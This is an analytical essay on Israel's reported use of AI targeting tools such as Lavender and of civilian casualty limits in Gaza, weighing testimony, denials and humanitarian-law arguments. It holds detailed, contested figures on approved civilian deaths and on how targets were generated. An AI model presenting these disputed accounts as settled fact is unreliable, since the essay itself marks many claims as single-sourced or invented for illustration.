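The sources say that the army approved particular strikes on senior commanders knowing how many deaths to expect. B. said that the army knew it would kill more than 100 civilians when it bombed Shuja'iya on 2 December 2023 to kill Wisam Farhat, who led a Hamas battalion there. Another source said that the army authorised about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October. It had only an imprecise location for him and destroyed several buildings. A paramedic at the scene counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, and residents kept digging for five days. The final toll is unknown, so it cannot be compared with the approved figure.

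+972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* supports these accounts with interviews with 15 officers from military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency. They said the army authorised "triple-digit" civilian deaths when it hunted senior Hamas commanders underground, and discussed the expected numbers with American officials in real time. Kingsley's investigation also reported that senior Israeli commanders on a few occasions approved strikes they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

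*NAZA* reported the highest figure, from an interviewee who recalled an approval for 500 civilian deaths in an attack on a single target. The IDF called this "completely false" and said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza in which it expected 500 civilian deaths "or anything near that number". The claim rests on one anonymous man whose role outsiders cannot check, and no other account describes an approved toll that high. The denial does not contradict the better-supported cases involving a figure of 100, which is not near 500, but it is unclear whether it covers a figure of 300.

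Abraham and Szor also report one officer's testimony that, in hundreds of cases, he knew families were going about their evening, with a television on or a baby crying, before he cleared the strike. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." In the directors' view, the purpose was the killing itself, and the presence of a militant was incidental. The officer's testimony is strong evidence that deaths were foreseen, and it shows how he understood the purpose, but it cannot establish the purpose of the commanders who set the limits.

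### The case for the calculation

Defenders of the military argue that the film presents a safeguard as evidence of wrongdoing. They point out that the law requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which requires estimating that harm first. They also argue that an army indifferent to civilians would have no reason to build a system for counting them. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* quotes Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, on how the estimate can reduce harm. If bombing a building from one side would hit the house next door, planners can attack from the side that faces open ground or use a more precise weapon.

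According to Zehavi, a figure of 500 on a planning chart is a warning that should prompt planners to call for an evacuation, change the munition or cancel the strike. In *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, Grobman (2026) argues that such estimates were inputs to operational decisions and that the film wrongly presents them as the decisions themselves. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of those decisions. The claim about 500 could be explained if the interviewee saw an estimate and mistook it for an approval, though he described it as an approval.

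There is also evidence that the calculation stopped strikes. The IDF has published footage from 2021 of pilots calling off an attack because children were there. NewsBusters, a conservative American site that criticises the media, quotes Israeli officials on a similar video released in November 2023. The reserve colonel told Eichner that crews can delay an attack or change the bomb, and that drones may scan the area first. He had not seen the film and was responding to descriptions of it, but he was describing work he had done himself.

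The most persuasive evidence comes from B., a critic of the policy, who complained that when the limit fell to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because he could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. He had no reason to invent a rule that restrained the army, and his complaint shows that officers obeyed the limit even when it frustrated them. This counts heavily against the claim that civilian deaths were the aim, at least in the strikes he worked on. But families protected by the limit of five lost that protection when commanders raised the limit again.

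The Jerusalem Post's article concludes that the real dispute is over what the limits were, how reliable the estimates were, and what happened when an estimate came close to a limit. The question of what the limits were is the closest to settled. A limit of about 20 for junior militants in October 2023 is well supported, several sources support approvals above 100, and one supports a figure of 500. The military has published no comparison of its estimates with actual deaths, and its critics can point to individual errors but have no error rate.

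The hardest question to settle is whether anyone still weighed individual cases. The military told Abraham that it assesses each target individually and does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. The colonel describes a pilot making such a judgement in the cockpit, asking what the operation would achieve and what it would risk. But his example is a strike on a brigade commander, and Abraham's sources deny that anyone weighed individual cases for junior targets. Senior officers did argue about civilian deaths later in the war. Ynet's *Gaza war exposes rifts within IDF over civilian casualties* reports that a senior defence official feared a "crisis of trust" between the air force and Southern Command, which runs operations in Gaza, over the number of civilians that strikes were killing.

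Strikes cancelled for exceeding the limit do not show whether officers weighed the expected deaths against the target's value or only applied the limit, because either would lead to cancellation. If an officer with a limit of 20 had sometimes refused a strike expected to kill eight people because the target was not worth eight lives, that would show the officer was still weighing the two. None of the officers who described strikes on junior militants recalled a refusal of that kind.

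## Whether the reported practice met the law of targeting

In a targeting process, humanitarian law is supposed to limit every other layer of reasons. Under the counterfactual test, a practice follows the law only if its outcome would change when the legally relevant facts changed. A commander who bombs a house without checking has broken the duty to verify, even if the only person killed is a militant who lived there alone. If a commander checks carefully but is deceived, the strike may have been lawful even though a civilian died.

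### The duties and how far they bind Israel

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat him as one. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Whether that decision was lawful depends on the information reasonably available at the time. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

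Israel never joined the treaty, so these duties bind it only as customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that parallel customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, says that Israel abides by the customary rules reflected in the treaty, including proportionality. In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024), the law professor Michael Schmitt writes that Israel accepts the treaty's definition of a military objective as customary law. He also treats verification as a customary duty.

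The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt is less firmly established than the duty to verify targets. The United States, which, like Israel, is not a party to the treaty, has at times acknowledged only a duty to take feasible precautions in good faith. A case against the Israeli practice is therefore stronger if it rests on the duty to verify rather than on the presumption.

### Different facts, different conclusions

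Legal analyses of the two systems reach different conclusions, largely because they start from different facts. Schmitt relied heavily on the IDF's description, in which Lavender is a database that analysts can query. If the military intercepts a call about a planned rocket attack, for example, an analyst can look up everything collected on the caller before deciding whether he is a lawful target. On this account, neither system is inherently unlawful. Targeting errors often happen because analysts miss relevant intelligence, and software that finds it should reduce them. Schmitt thought one could even argue that failing to use such systems could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. He stressed that he had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used them.

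Schmitt also thought that criticism of the 20-second check ignored the rest of the targeting process. But he wrote that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher quickly, while a suspected fighter who is not in a firefight takes far more work. A junior militant at home with his family is closer to the suspected fighter than to the launcher. Schmitt's defence of the short check therefore depends on somebody examining the man's status properly at another stage. The IDF says this happened, but the officers said the later stages dealt with where the man was and how many civilians would die.

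In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) used Abraham's report as an illustration without vouching for it. Most legal discussion had focused on the person who approves the software's output. Wolf argued that mistakes can enter much earlier, and that the duty to verify applies at every stage where they can. In his example, analysts carefully establish that a factory is a military objective. To protect the pilots, the commander orders them to bomb from so high that they cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones, and they hit the wrong one.

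The table applies his stages to the officers' account of Gaza.

| Stage | Possible mistake | What the officers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification: deciding which groups are lawful targets | Counting a group of civilians as fighters | The army sometimes counted police and civil defence workers as operatives |
| Choosing a method of classification | Using a method that makes more mistakes than a feasible alternative | The army approved sweeping use of Lavender's list after checking a sample |
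| Choosing the features | Relying on traits that many civilians share | The software used contacts and changes of phone or address |
| Classifying each person | Failing to catch the software's errors | Some reviewers checked only the target's sex |
| Identifying and locating the target | Attacking the wrong person or an empty home | Phones changed hands, and some strikes came hours after the alert |

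Errors at different stages compound, so careful work at one stage cannot make up for carelessness at another. Suppose that 90 percent of the names are right, as the army's sample implied, and that the listed man is in the house in 90 percent of strikes. (The second figure is invented.) If the two kinds of error are unrelated, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of strikes hit a militant.

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, examined facial recognition, which Israel was using in Gaza, according to the New York Times. It is not publicly known whether Lavender uses the results. Facial recognition gives only a probability that two images show the same person. Choosing the threshold for a match involves the same trade-off as choosing Lavender's cutoff. Andersin concluded that, depending on the conditions, the technology can make identification more accurate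 if commanders understand it and take enough time to verify its results.

Even a perfect facial recognition match shows only who someone is. Andersin explains in Articles of War's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that it cannot show whether the person is a civilian, or a fighter whom the law protects because he has surrendered or been wounded. She cites whistleblowers who said the system had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants, leading to arrests and interrogations. An interrogator may discover such a mistake, but no one can correct it after an air strike. Andersin considers the reported check of a target's sex unlawful even if officers used it only occasionally.

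Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, go further in their June 2026 paper *Automating civilian harm*, arguing, as they explained in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. Rehak gave more of the reasoning in a talk summarised in the *Bericht* (2026) of the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a German data-protection association. He argued that if officers can lower the cutoff on days when the system finds no enemies, the system may be serving a quota of strikes. He regards a configuration that allows this as a mass violation in itself. He also argued that errors are part of how such a system works, so an army cannot dismiss them as isolated wrong decisions.

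The objection to the cutoff is serious, because lowering it to meet demand exposes more people to attack for a reason unrelated to anything they have done. But an adjustable cutoff is not unlawful in itself. An army could also raise it after finding too many mistakes, and in Wolf's account, commanders choosing a cutoff must weigh wrongly listed civilians against missed militants. The legal problem is lowering the cutoff without finding out how many more civilians it would add to the list.

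Rehak's *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm. That claim is harder to reconcile with B.'s complaint that a lower casualty limit had stopped him from attacking. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes more cautiously that the tools' faulty data and inexact approximations create a risk of violations.

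### Whether membership is enough

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the officers' account. One concerns junior militants whom the army bombed at home, perhaps while they slept. Civilians who take part in fighting lose their protection only while they do so, but on the usual view an enemy may attack members of an organised armed group at any time, as it may attack soldiers.

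It can be hard to establish whether someone is a member of an armed group. Articles of War's *Why Yahya Sinwar Was Not Hors de Combat* (2024), an analysis of the killing of Hamas's leader, calls his membership a complicated question that depends heavily on the facts, because Hamas has several parts. If membership was difficult to establish even for the best-known man in Hamas, a likeness score and a male voice could hardly establish it for an unknown person.

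Lawyers also disagree about what membership requires. On a broad view, it covers everyone in the military wing, including its cooks and clerks. The ICRC says parties may target only fighters and civilians who are directly participating in hostilities, and in its 2009 guidance it counts people as fighters only if they have a continuous combat function. Many of the people on Lavender's list may have been lawful targets on the broad view but not on the ICRC's. But if the army attacked civil defence workers who did not fight, or men who had genuinely left the group, because of their scores, neither view would make those attacks lawful.

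Membership does not settle how or where to attack either. An attacker who may lawfully kill a man at any hour still has to consider whether another time, place or weapon would endanger fewer civilians. Wolf writes that attacking targets at home would appear to maximize collateral damage, whereas the law requires feasible steps to reduce it.

### What was feasible

Lawyers usually define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if the civilian lives it saves outweigh its military disadvantages. The same improvement can therefore be compulsory for one system and optional for another. On a list of 1,000 names, halving a 20% error rate removes 100 wrong names, while halving a 1% error rate removes only five, which might not justify a long delay.

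The comparison favours a longer check in Lavender's case. Suppose that an hour spent on each of the 37,000 names would catch half of the roughly 3,700 wrong ones. Removing each of those 1,850 people from the list would have taken 20 hours of work, and might also have spared relatives who would have died with them. The share caught is an assumption, and the army would have missed some militants who moved during the delay and others whom reviewers wrongly rejected as targets. But if it could leave these low-ranking men alone to save munitions, as E. recalled, it could probably have accepted missing some of them for a longer check too.

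*Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, published in The Cipher Brief, gives the opposing case. Its writers had visited Israel with retired American commanders and received briefings from the IDF. They point out that as many as five Israeli divisions were fighting some 35,000 to 40,000 militants, and argue that an army must take a precaution only if it can do so without compromising the military advantage. They say no commander would warn civilians of an air raid if the warning also alerted the enemy's air defences. They add that Israel's earlier practice of phoning residents or firing warning shots went beyond what most armies do, so using these measures less does not show that Israel broke the law.

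This answer is reasonable for warnings, since a call to the family would also have warned the militant to leave. It is less convincing for verification, because reading a man's file or listening to his calls does not alert him. These checks mainly require time and staff, and the army was partly responsible for the shortage of both.

Military practice may change what "feasible" means. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock explains that humanitarian law contains open standards that leave commanders discretion, and that practice shapes how people interpret them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could decline as states accept less human judgement and substitute probabilities for legal assessment. If enough armies adopted very short checks, lawyers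 might eventually accept them as sufficient. The checks would then comply with the law only because the law had adapted to them, whereas tracking requires the law to shape practice.

### Whether a known error rate defeats reasonable belief

The law does not require certainty. Schmitt gives the standard as reasonable grounds to believe that a person is a lawful target, with no percentage attached. Even a uniform is only indirect evidence that its wearer is a soldier, as Wolf points out, although in a war between regular armies the chance of a mistake may be small enough to ignore. If an analyst had studied a man's file and was 90 percent sure that he was a militant, many officers would probably consider that belief reasonable.

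Lavender's reported 90 percent is different, because it is an average across a list. Suppose that four-fifths of the names have a 99 percent chance of being right and the other fifth have a 54 percent chance:

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%

On a list of 37,000, this would leave 7,400 people about whom the software is little better than chance. The figures are invented, but a list can easily be reliable on average and unreliable about people near the cutoff. The duties to verify a target and to resolve doubt in a person's favour apply to each person attacked. An officer who knows only that a man is on the list cannot tell whether that man is one of the doubtful cases.

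An officer's belief is also harder to defend if evidence already on file would have overturned it. Wolf writes that a method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if its error rate is extremely high and human reviewers do not correct the errors, though he sets no figure. If the rate is lower, an army may use the method but must still take feasible steps to improve it. Measuring the error rate is one of those steps, so the army's sample counts in its favour. But according to the officers, the army responded to the result by reducing checks.

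Andersin considers it decisive that sources described no mechanism for detecting mistakes. She argues that it is unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards if civilian deaths are foreseeable. A known error rate does not necessarily make every belief based on the software unreasonable, but it does make a failure to check much harder to excuse, because the army knew roughly how many wrong names a better check might find.

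### Whether a preset number can replace a judgement

A casualty limit sets one figure for a whole class of targets, so it could replace a proportionality judgement only if every target in the class had the same military value. Under the limit that Abraham's sources described for junior militants, the same figure would have applied to a man who built rockets and a man who guarded an empty storeroom.

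A limit on deaths also leaves out the injuries and damage to civilian property that the rule covers. Under such a limit, a strike that would kill nine civilians and injure nobody counts the same as one that would kill nine, maim thirty and destroy a block of flats, though a commander could reasonably see only the second as excessive.

Defenders of the army also say that a preset limit does not settle whether a strike is lawful. The Cipher Brief treats the limit as a cap on an officer's authority. It says the commander must still weigh each attack, because an enemy's value depends on what he does, and an attack can therefore be disproportionate below the limit or proportionate above it. This is a good defence of having limits, but it means that officers who treated them as blanket permission, as Abraham's sources described, skipped a judgement that the law requires. The Cipher Brief says that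 commanders cancelled many proposed attacks they could have authorised, but gives no number and no examples involving junior militants.

*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* argues that an attacker must exhaust all feasible precautions before and during a proportionality assessment. Before asking whether 15 deaths would be excessive, a commander would have to ask whether aircraft could strike the man when he was away from his family, or with a weapon that would destroy only one floor. C.'s account suggests that nobody asked this about junior targets.

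The duty to cancel seems to have had some effect, since pilots did call off attacks. But it applies only when a problem becomes apparent, so it gives little protection if nobody checks for one. Before the airstrike that came seven hours after an alert, a second check might have shown that the target had left and two other families were inside. Wolf's analysis addresses this gap by treating identifying and locating the target as a stage that needs its own verification.

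### Single attacks and the total

The rule of proportionality applies to each attack, but much of the criticism concerns the total number of deaths. In principle, commanders could order 1,000 strikes that were each expected to kill ten civilians, and every strike could be lawful even though 10,000 people died. On this view, the total does not show that anyone broke the law, so lawyers have to examine each strike.

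One reply is that *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may go to war, does assess the whole campaign, because it requires force used in self-defence to be proportionate to its defensive purpose. Articles of War's *Israel’s Jus ad Bellum and LOAC Obligations* (2024) considers how a state's obligations might change if it starts winning but cannot completely defeat its enemy, though it reaches no definite conclusion about Israel. Israel rejects this test for Gaza. According to Articles of War's *Ruminations on the Legal, Policy, and Moral Aspects of Proportionality* (2024), it says its response to 7 October was part of an armed conflict already under way, so only the proportionality rule for conducting hostilities applies. The same article holds that both the overall offensive and individual operations must comply with the law of armed conflict.

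Total civilian deaths also matter to the legality of individual strikes, because they show what commanders should expect. Suppose software predicts five civilian deaths for each house struck, but the true average is ten. The first commander may reasonably rely on the prediction. After 50 strikes, 500 civilians have died instead of the predicted 250. Those strikes may all have been lawful, but a commander who ignores this record and still expects five deaths from the next strike is being unreasonable.

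Wolf quotes the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia as saying that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about potential targets. By the same reasoning, an army that does not check the results of its strikes should not be able to defend a bad estimate by saying that its commanders never learned of the error. The Israeli army reportedly did not count the dead after strikes on junior targets.

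Some of the decisions also covered thousands of people at once, such as approving Lavender's list or setting a casualty limit for every junior militant. Wolf's cost-benefit comparison fits these decisions well, because an error rate describes a method rather than a single strike. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians also covers military operations as a whole. Assessing each strike alone would miss the most important choice, which was to use a method expected to misidentify thousands of people if the army applied it to the full list.

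*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, looks for causes of civilian harm that recur across many attacks. These include overbroad definitions of military objectives, heavy explosives in populated areas and AI systems that generate targets faster than people can validate them. Such patterns can show that a policy needs correcting, but not which strikes were unlawful. The dead include militants, and Hamas's use of civilian buildings can increase the toll even of lawful attacks. To judge a particular strike, an investigator would need to know what its commander expected and what else he could have found out.

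## Which level of reasons the strikes followed

The counterfactual test is whether a strike would have gone differently if a particular reason had been different. One way to apply it is to compare strikes before and after one reason changed while others stayed the same. For example, the army changed its casualty limits several times during the war, while the law stayed the same. Such comparisons are rough because ammunition ran short, families fled and foreign pressure grew over the same months. Most of the evidence also concerns strikes on junior militants in their homes in the autumn of 2023, and strikes on senior commanders may have followed different reasons.

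### Reviewers' doubts

Some of the officers who spoke to Abraham had doubts about their work. One was surprised when the army asked him to bomb a house to kill an unimportant foot soldier, and nicknamed such men "garbage targets". B. felt that knowingly killing more than 100 civilians to reach the battalion commander in Shuja'iya crossed "some red line". Neither man mentions objecting to a superior, so these accounts show only that their private doubts did not stop the bombing.

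The objections people did voice also had little effect, at least at first. According to internal military assessments cited by Kingsley, air force analysts spent November and December 2023 urging colleagues to use more drones to check for civilians. Little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. From November, senior American special operations officers also repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the method of estimating civilian deaths was producing catastrophically imprecise results. Many of these people, though not reviewers themselves, probably had more influence than a reviewer did.

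Reviewers' judgement had some effect. They could reject a target who was a woman, and in the stricter units a listener had to decide whether a man on the phone had described a role in Hamas's military wing. Officers could also put more people at risk, as one did by adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system. But even a refusal might have changed only which house the air force bombed. C. told Abraham that nobody cared if an attack did not go ahead, because there were another 36,000 targets.

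Officers who talked a superior out of a strike may have had less reason to contact a journalist, so such cases could be underrepresented in the testimony. From what is known, the strikes on junior militants followed reviewers' reasons weakly, though somewhat more closely in units that required real evidence of membership.

### Changes in the limits and the cutoff

The army's protocols had four levels of permitted risk to civilians. According to Kingsley, Level Zero allowed no civilian deaths, and Levels One, Two and Three allowed up to five, ten and 20. On 7 October a single order made Level Three the standard, changing what officers could do across the whole campaign.

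B.'s account of the limit for junior militants covers both parts of the counterfactual test. When the limit fell to five, his team could not bomb a house with the whole family at home, but they could when it rose again, even if the people in the houses and the officers approving the strikes were the same.

Kingsley's investigation compares how the air force targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2014 and 2023. In August 2014, when the air force wanted to destroy his home, officers phoned two neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. The order of 7 October 2023 made such projectiles optional. Three days later an aircraft bombed the house of al-Najjar's siblings without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 of his relatives, according to his brother. The target and the law were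 the same in both years, but the orders were different. This is only one case, and the army may have withheld a warning partly because he had escaped in 2014.

The number of bombs also fell as the rules tightened. In November, the army halved the limit on how many civilians a strike could endanger for many junior targets. By late January, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November, and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May. The tighter rules do not fully explain the drop. Officers told +972 Magazine that American pressure had helped to end the mass production of junior targets. By then most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed, so software that linked people to houses was also less useful.

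Lowering the score cutoff also directly turned people into targets, without any change in what they had done. The main evidence that strikes did not follow commanders' limits and cutoffs comes from the first week, when, by B.'s account, officers hardly counted the people in each house. From the second week onwards, the strikes followed them closely, and more closely than any other set of reasons.

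### The law's reasons

A system that followed the rule of proportionality would accept more or fewer civilian deaths only when the relevant facts changed, such as the value of the target. The military says the facts did change, and told the New York Times that the scale of Hamas's attack, its use of civilian areas and its tunnels all affected how the rules applied. That could justify accepting more risk to civilians after 7 October than before.

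A change in military value is a weaker explanation for the shifts B. described, in which the limit dropped from 15 to five after a week and then rose again. A junior fighter's military value is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds and recovered so quickly, though this argument depends on B.'s memory. The later tightening is easier to defend, since Hamas may have posed less of a threat by January, but Kingsley places it amid a global outcry. Foreign anger gives a government a reason to change its policy without changing a target's military value.

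The law also requires an attacker to respond if the situation changes before the bomb falls. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad. When it struck, intelligence officers had not checked where he was or who was with him for seven hours. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. His departure was a decisive reason not to strike, but nobody found out about it in time.

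However, The Jerusalem Post points out that, in Abraham's own reporting, some attacks on suspected junior militants did not go ahead because of the expected harm. Pilots have also called off attacks after seeing children. If A. is right, the army's international law department approved the limit of 20 in advance as a general rule, and officers then applied it without reconsidering whether each strike was lawful. The strikes on junior militants therefore partly followed the law, mostly because the orders included some of its requirements.

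### What commanders and ministers wanted

In January 2024 Netanyahu said he had directed the army to eliminate Hamas, return the hostages and ensure that Gaza would never again threaten Israel, according to Israel National News. Israel's leaders had disagreed about these aims from the first day of the war. The Times of Israel's *‘Ignore them’* reports minutes of a cabinet meeting on 7 October at which Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, and Bezalel Smotrich, the finance minister, wanted to leave the hostages out of the official goals.

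The goal of destroying Hamas covered its ability to govern as well as its fighters. When the military's spokesman said that Israel could not eliminate Hamas, the Prime Minister's Office replied that the cabinet had made destroying its "military and governing capabilities" an objective, Israel National News reported. Police officers and civil defence workers help Hamas govern, so this objective could explain why the army sometimes counted them as operatives. No source describes an order linking the objective to that practice.

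Other statements suggest a wish for destruction on a larger scale. On 7 October Netanyahu promised to turn the places where Hamas operated "into rubble". Halevi's wife later recalled him telling her that morning that Gaza would be destroyed. In a recording broadcast in August 2025, Aharon Haliva, who headed military intelligence when the war began, said that 50 Palestinians had to die for every Israeli killed on 7 October, and that it did not matter if they were children. A joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian that month cites Halevi's and Haliva's remarks. Haliva's remark is especially troubling because his directorate produced the targets. Still, he made it long after the first strikes, and nobody has published an order that used his ratio.

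Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) recounts that some 48 hours into the war, Halevi told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don’t care about targets," Netanyahu reportedly said, and told him to bring down buildings. The Libertarian Institute's *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (2025) traces the story to the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea and his unnamed sources, so the evidence is one journalist's account of a closed meeting. The retellings also differ on an important number, since in the Institute's version Halevi was reporting 1,500 targets a day.

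If the account is accurate, the prime minister demanded more destruction than the targeting process could supply, and the process restrained the army to some degree, because Halevi treated the lack of approved targets as an obstacle. Ben Daniel argues that AI removed that obstacle. In his view, Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the beginning, and AI let them carry it out through thousands of separate strikes that each looked legally defensible.

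The evidence supports part of this argument. Eleven officers and officials told the New York Times that the air force had used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days. Without new names, strikes on approved targets would have slowed. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war.

The figures do not show that the army met Netanyahu's demand, however. On Ben Daniel's numbers, the air force struck about 750 targets a day before the exchange, and the army averaged about 410 a day over the following 33 days:

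(15,000 − 1,500) / 33 ≈ 409

AI may have kept the campaign from slowing further, but the pace did not rise towards 5,000. The exchange also came two days after the order that set the limit of 20, so it cannot explain that order. The exchange could have contributed to the sweeping approval of Lavender later in October, though no source reports a connection.

Lavender's list of suspected militants probably accounts for only part of the destruction Ben Daniel cites, which is a further difficulty for his claim about scale. The UN satellite analysis he cites found about 193,000 damaged or destroyed buildings by July 2025, roughly 78 percent of all structures in Gaza. That is five times the number of people on the list at its peak, although one strike can damage several buildings. One of Abraham's sources also described bombing evacuated high-rises just for "deterrence", which did not require a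 named person.

The officers who produced targets were under pressure to produce more. A., for example, recalled an instruction to bomb whatever they could. It is unclear how much of the pressure came from ministers and how much from generals. Kingsley reports that the political leadership sometimes had to approve strikes endangering more than 100 civilians, so ministers did make some individual decisions. By August 2026, during a ceasefire, defence and political officials were openly quarrelling over political control of individual strikes. Defence officials told The Jerusalem Post that government policy had made the army miss chances to strike Hamas operatives. Political officials called this a lie and said the army had not brought them a single targeted killing to approve that week.

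The strikes in 2023 therefore closely followed a general demand for more attacks, but there is only partial evidence that they followed the government's particular aims. Netanyahu insisted in January 2024 that the war must continue until Israel had met every goal, yet by the end of that month the army had tightened its limits again, so something other than the stated aims was affecting the strikes. RUSI attributes most of the fall in civilian deaths after the first months to international pressure.

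### Civilians' interests

Once a house became a target, the army mainly considered how many people lived there. A. told Abraham that the 20 civilians the army was allowed to kill alongside a junior operative might all be children. If they had been 20 adults instead, the count and the decision would have been the same.

The number itself often responded poorly to the people it represented. On 16 November 2023 the air force hit a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military told the New York Times that it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war, but dozens of relatives had since moved in, and two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside. Most of the neighbourhood had left. If nine-tenths of the residents had gone (an assumed figure), the army's formula would have predicted one or two people in the house:

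16 × 0.1 = 1.6

At least 42 people died. The estimate of how many people were in the house fell as the district emptied, but the actual number rose because those who stayed in the district gathered there. Phone service had failed across Gaza several hours before the strike, so even an attempt to trace the residents' phones might have suggested that the house was empty.

Israel most clearly treated civilians as people who could act to save themselves when it warned them. It ordered mass evacuations, dropped leaflets and posted maps of coming operations. These measures could save people able to leave but did little for families who stayed. Some officers also traced the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said staff often lacked the time or resources for such surveillance, particularly for low-ranking targets.

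Public anger abroad may have protected civilians more than anything the army learned about the people in a particular house. The strikes tracked civilians' interests weakly, except through the count of civilians, which was unreliable.

### What the casualty database can show

In their August 2025 investigation, +972, Local Call and the Guardian published figures from a classified database kept by Israel's military intelligence directorate. It listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the directorate believed that Israel had killed about 8,900 of them, counting 7,330 deaths as certain and 1,570 as probable. Gaza's health ministry had by then recorded 53,000 deaths:

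8,900 / 53,000 ≈ 17%

The investigation concluded that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians, or about five for every fighter. Israeli officials had given much lower ratios. Netanyahu had put the ratio at about one to one, which would require 26,500 dead fighters, three times the number in the database.

The army confirmed that the database existed. Its first reply, at the end of July, did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its response and called the figures incorrect, but did not provide correct ones.

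"At least" is too strong, because the database probably omits some fighters. The investigation's sources said that it left out militants whom the army could not identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. Halevi said in January 2025 that Israel had killed 20,000 militants. If 20,000 of the 53,000 dead were fighters, about 62 percent would have been civilians. But studies suggest that the health ministry missed many deaths, which could push the civilian share above 83 percent. The database is still a better source than the early army totals. An official security source told the investigation that those totals had relied on commanders' estimates, whereas the people in the database were examined individually.

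Even a perfect count of militant and civilian deaths would be weak evidence of how the army chose its targets. Suppose the software identifies militants without error, and each of 100 strikes kills the intended man and five civilians. Militants then make up 100 of the 600 dead, or 17 percent. If the software is instead wrong about half the intended men, but each strike kills only two civilians besides the intended man, militants make up 50 of the 300 dead, which is also 17 percent.

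The real total also covers 19 months and combines air strikes with shelling and shooting by ground troops. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) uses data from the conflict monitor Acled and reports a still higher civilian share from March 2025. That was about a year after officers said the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. A very high civilian share therefore need not result from Lavender.

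Investigators could make better use of the database by comparing Lavender's nominations with the names in it. Its sources said that those names came from the armed groups' internal documents, which the army had captured, so the comparison would show how many nominations the documents supported. This would be a better check than one relying on the phone records that produced the scores, though a missing name would not prove that someone was a civilian.

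### Three explanations compared

One explanation is that the strikes followed command policy. Commanders decided whom to attack and how many civilians could die, and the software and its users carried out those decisions. Another is that the strikes followed a count of targets produced, which had replaced the purpose the targets were supposed to serve. The third, closest to the military's account, is that the strikes followed the law imperfectly, with errors caused by haste, poor information and an enemy who hid among civilians.

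Noah Sylvia's analysis for RUSI, subtitled "A Case of Misplaced Purpose", is closest to the production explanation. He argues that the military used AI to expand and speed up its targeting when it could have used it to make targeting more accurate. His strongest evidence is that the army showed no sign of learning from its strikes. An army trying to destroy Hamas would want to know whether each bomb had killed the man it was meant for, but an intelligence source told Local Call that after strikes on junior targets, officers learned only whether the building had blown up.

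Other evidence supports this. Three sources told the 2025 investigation that Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, sent his subordinates a daily "war dashboard" showing how many militants Israel had killed. One compared it to watching a football game. The number of militants killed is closer to the war's stated aim than a count of targets, but an intelligence source who accompanied ground forces said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". If soldiers report the dead as militants whoever they were, the number can rise without any progress against Hamas. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Why ‘NAZA’ terrifies Israel's liberal elite*, notes that the intelligence soldiers in the film speak of datasets, thresholds and optimization. These words fit a production process, though engineers would also use them to describe a careful system.

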